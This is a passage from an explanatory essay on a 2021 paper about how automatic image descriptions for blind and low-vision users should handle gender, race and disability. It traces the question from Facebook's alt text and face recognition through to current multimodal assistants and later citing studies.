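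The two companies agree that a face doesn't reveal a person's gender identity. Google concluded that it should stop guessing gender, while Amazon kept guessing and added a warning.

Facebook still has AAT, and the American Foundation for the Blind lists it among Facebook's accessibility features. But no current page was found where Meta, Facebook's parent company, states a policy on gender or race tags. The most recent public explanation of why AAT leaves out gender is in the 2017 research paper.

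## Why did the authors conclude that there is no easy way to describe people automatically?

Hanley and colleagues give three reasons an organization might hesitate before describing a person: the description may be wrong, the category may have no clear meaning or no visible sign, or the detail may be correct and visible but inappropriate to include. They warn companies that solving one of these problems does not justify going ahead, because the other two may remain.

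### Accuracy, categories and salience

Accuracy is the most familiar problem, and the one Facebook's confidence thresholds were meant to address.

A confidence threshold only helps if there is a right answer the software could find, and Hanley and colleagues doubt that there is one for many identity categories. Their doubt is partly ontological (about what the categories are). Race, gender and disability are social constructs whose boundaries shift with time, place and politics, and nobody can say exactly where "young" ends. It is also partly epistemological (about what a picture can show). Many disabilities have no outward sign, and race and gender involve much more than appearance. A 98% confidence score for the tag "woman" reflects how closely the picture resembles others with that label, not how the person identifies.

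Whether a trait is worth mentioning depends partly on the image. Race and gender are central to some photographs, while in others mentioning them would be pointless or even insulting. Facebook used one list of tags for every picture on the site, and such a list can't account for what a particular picture is about.

How a person should be described also depends on who is listening, who is in the photo and who posted it. For *It's Complicated* (2021), Bennett, Gleason and colleagues interviewed 25 screen reader users who were also Black, Indigenous, people of color, non-binary or transgender. Most of them left out their race, gender and disabilities when they described photos of themselves for friends, who already knew. But 19 wanted information about other people's appearance when the conversation was about identity. One Black DeafBlind man didn't know that an activist he was disagreeing with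 online was a woman until she told him he was communicating in a way typical of a man talking to a woman.

### The wheelchair

To show that these problems are separate, Hanley and colleagues choose the tag "wheelchair", which ought to be easy. They assume that software could recognize most wheelchairs with high confidence, so accuracy is not a concern. People also agree fairly well on what a wheelchair is, and a photograph can show one, so the tag avoids the difficulties of "woman", "young" or "Asian".

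Even if software correctly identifies a wheelchair in a photo, someone still has to decide whether to mention it. In a photo of a protest about access to public buildings, the wheelchair may be essential to the meaning. In a photo of a birthday dinner, the same tag might needlessly draw attention to one guest's disability. The tag would be accurate in both photos, so a higher confidence score would not help anyone decide when to include it.

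As evidence that automatic descriptions should sometimes mention assistive equipment, the authors cite Bennett and colleagues' finding that most participants (seventeen) mentioned it, including white canes and guide dogs, when describing photos of themselves. But these people had chosen what to disclose, usually to friends. If a platform tagged every wheelchair automatically, the person in the photo would lose that choice, so the finding only weakly supports automatic tagging.

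### Describing only what is visible

A company could avoid the trouble with identity categories by describing hair, clothing and jewelry instead and letting listeners draw their own conclusions. The Cooper Hewitt recommends this when a writer doesn't know a person's gender. Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 people, and 24 preferred language about appearance to language that presumes an identity if the describer can't confirm how the person identifies or the person doesn't want to disclose it to everyone. When the describer can find out, participants wanted the person's own words.

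Hanley and colleagues explain this agreement as a balance between two kinds of autonomy. The people in the photo can still define themselves, or decline to. BLV listeners can infer somebody's gender from a beard, or choose not to, just as sighted people can. A company that withheld every such clue would be deciding for listeners which inferences are proper, which the authors think could be paternalistic. They also point out that a listener's guess stays private, while a gender tag from Facebook is available to other users, and the person it describes may come across it.

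But the company still decides which features are salient enough to tag, and what a blind listener can infer about a person's gender depends on that choice. Sighted people judge gender from many features, some too subtle for them to list, while the software supplies a few obvious ones.

Having few clues also gives each one more weight. A listener who hears only "person" and "red nail polish" may take the nail polish as a stronger sign of gender than it would seem in the photo. Clues affect one another too, so "long hair" may suggest something different when followed by "guitar". These effects are plausible, but the authors had no data on what listeners infer, and they say the question needs study. They note that earlier research repeatedly found BLV users cautious about thin or unreliable descriptions, which should reduce the danger.

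The authors' most basic objection is that nobody can separate visible features cleanly from social categories. People in a very homogeneous society might not need words for skin tone or eye shape. These features stand out because societies have used them to sort people. That seems right, but it only shows that such descriptions aren't neutral. A company could agree and still reasonably prefer "long hair" to "woman", since the picture at least shows the hair.

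Some of Bennett and colleagues' participants had more practical reservations. One asked what "medium skin tone" means to somebody who can't perceive color. Others worried that "light" and "dark" encourage colorism, prejudice based on skin shade. A few non-binary and transgender participants wanted descriptions to affirm them by stating their gender correctly, which a list of visible features can't do.

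### Naming people instead

The other option is to use facial recognition and give the person's name. The paper's example is "Margot Hanley" in place of "woman" or "long hair". Someone who knows her can fill in the rest from memory, so the company has fewer decisions to make about categories and salience. The company could also match the name to details she has shared in her own profile, such as her gender. Bennett and colleagues' participants accepted a profile as a source when the describer couldn't ask directly. Using profiles probably comes closest to solving the problem of categories, because the person described supplies the answer.

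However, a name is not much use to a listener who has never heard of the person. Outside social networks and private photo collections, the method would mostly help with public figures. Even a friend's name leaves out details such as a new hair color.

Hanley and colleagues also worry about the people in the photos, who had to opt in before Facebook could name them. If software will otherwise guess at their identity or appearance, people may opt in to avoid that, even though they would rather have neither. Blind users may feel that they are forcing this decision on their friends. Bennett and colleagues found that 24 of their 25 participants thought people must have control over how AI describes them, including the power to opt in or out, but a choice between two unwelcome options gives them little control.

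Facebook soon abandoned the method. *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* (Pesenti, 2021) announced on November 2, 2021, that Meta would shut down the system and delete more than a billion templates, the stored data that software used to match a face to a user. The Associated Press reported the decision the same day in *Facebook is ending its controversial face recognition system* (Ortutay, 2021). More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in. AAT had been identifying people in about 4% of photos, but this figure is hard to interpret because it apparently includes photos with nobody in them. After the change, AAT could still count the people in a photo but no longer named them.

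Pesenti, Meta's vice president of artificial intelligence, acknowledged that blind users would lose something valuable, since AAT could no longer tell them that a photo showed an old school friend. He gave two reasons for the change: growing public concern about face recognition and the lack of clear rules from regulators. He did not mention the pressure on other users to opt in.

### AI that writes full descriptions

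AAT produced lists of tags. General AI models now write whole descriptions and answer questions about them, which has affected the three problems to very different degrees.

Accuracy has improved the most. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 BLV people an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and collected 551 diary entries over two-week periods in late 2024. The researchers, who included Azenkot, a co-author of the 2021 paper, found no invented details in about 92% of the app's first descriptions. About 22% of its answers to follow-up questions were incorrect, and some of the errors were hard for a listener to notice, such as a wrong dose of medication. GPT-4o is now well behind current models, which very probably make fewer of these mistakes. The figures don't show how well the app described people,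 because the participants photographed everything from seat numbers to clay sculptures.

*Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence on that. The researchers interviewed 14 users of Be My AI, a tool for blind people built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and examined 50 of its descriptions. The tool stated people's gender, age and ethnicity, most of which Facebook had kept out of AAT or restricted. One participant enjoyed learning from a description that her friend was East Asian. But eight had problems with the tool's accuracy or sensitivity. It once got someone's gender wrong after mistaking a hidden ponytail for short hair.

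Some of these complaints are less about accuracy than about how people should be described, so better software can't resolve them. One participant was dissatisfied because Be My AI called a short-haired woman only "a person". Xie and colleagues discuss this as a failure to identify gender, but under the museums' guidelines "person" is the correct default. Another participant disliked hearing "an old woman" and suggested "a woman with grey hair", which follows the rule about visible features for age but not for gender.

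Fluent models can also speculate in ways that AAT's fixed list did not allow. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a description which suggests that a woman in military uniform may have a vision impairment and that her direct gaze is a way of compensating for it. Nothing in the image supports this, whereas in the wheelchair case the software could detect an object and the company had to decide whether to mention it. A single example doesn't show how common the problem is.

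Follow-up questions help most with salience, because listeners can decide what matters. Eleven of Xie and colleagues' 14 participants asked them, for example to check their makeup or learn more about people's expressions. But the model's output still determines what listeners hear first, and one participant said that it "doesn't know what to focus on". Someone who doesn't know there is a wheelchair in the photo is unlikely to ask about it. Giving the model more context could also help it identify what an image is about. *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024) had 12 BLV people compare ordinary AI descriptions with ones that took the image's context into account. However, a web page rarely explains how the listener and the person in the photo know each other.

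The people in the photos gain less from these improvements. When Bennett and colleagues asked about AI that describes race, gender and disability, six participants favored releasing it, nine wanted companies to wait until they had dealt with concerns such as bias, and ten doubted that it was appropriate at all. More accurate models might persuade some of the nine, but they would not satisfy participants who objected to fixed categories or feared that companies would exploit the data. An assistant like Be My AI does make an unwanted label less public than AAT does, because it gives the description to the person who asked instead of attaching it to a photo for everyone.

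It has also become harder to tell what a company's policy is. Facebook explained which kinds of words it had excluded. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gave GPT-4o no special rules for sensitive content and found its behavior inconsistent. It declined to identify names or addresses in some participants' letters but read out salary information and the full names on medical labels for others. No company policy from 2025 or 2026 on how such models should describe people's identities was found, so it is unclear which of these responses the developers intended.

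### How later researchers used the paper

Three later papers cite Hanley and colleagues on particular points, but none discusses the three kinds of uncertainty together. The closest in subject is *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which covers image tagging more generally. It distinguishes four ways a system can harm a social group: treating its boundaries as natural and fixed, stereotyping it, demeaning it, or erasing it. Remedies for these harms can conflict. If developers remove all gender tags, the system no longer implies that gender is visible, but it may describe a march of women suffragists as "people", "walking" and "street".

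Katzman and colleagues cite the 2021 paper and work by Bennett and colleagues when they suggest that developers of a system for BLV users might consider erasure worse than incorrect tags. The citation fairly uses the museums' argument against leaving things out, although Hanley and colleagues never rank the two harms. It is not independent recognition, because Barocas is an author of both papers and the acknowledgements of the 2021 paper include four of his six co-authors on the later one.

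Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, mention the paper more briefly, as one that looked to museums for inspiration. That is roughly correct, but Hanley and colleagues said they were not proposing that platforms simply copy museums. Birhane and her co-authors audited LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images paired with alt text from the web, and found pornographic, racist and stereotyped material in it. Their audit shows that alt text also matters because developers use it to train AI models, so a bad description can become a bad label. Hanley and colleagues don't discuss this in their paper.

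For *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* (2022), Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues surveyed 3,745 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Most accepted software that infers gender or skin color from a portrait for advertising, but not for hiring. Most rejected inferences about traits such as intelligence in both settings. The researchers accurately cite Hanley and colleagues for the point that an inference from an image can capture only the visible part of a concept. They also cite the 2021 paper, alongside another, for the claim that some systems are morally objectionable because they treat people as objects of categorization. That claim is stronger than anything in the 2021 paper, which reports objections to classifying people but doesn't conclude that companies should stop describing them.

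Engelmann and colleagues analyzed 29,760 written justifications from the survey and found that people considered either whether a face shows enough evidence to support an inference or whether making the inference would do any good. Some accepted an inference with too little evidence because it was relevant, while others accepted an irrelevant one because the evidence was good enough. Hanley and colleagues had warned companies against almost exactly this second mistake, mentioning a detail simply because the software can get it right.
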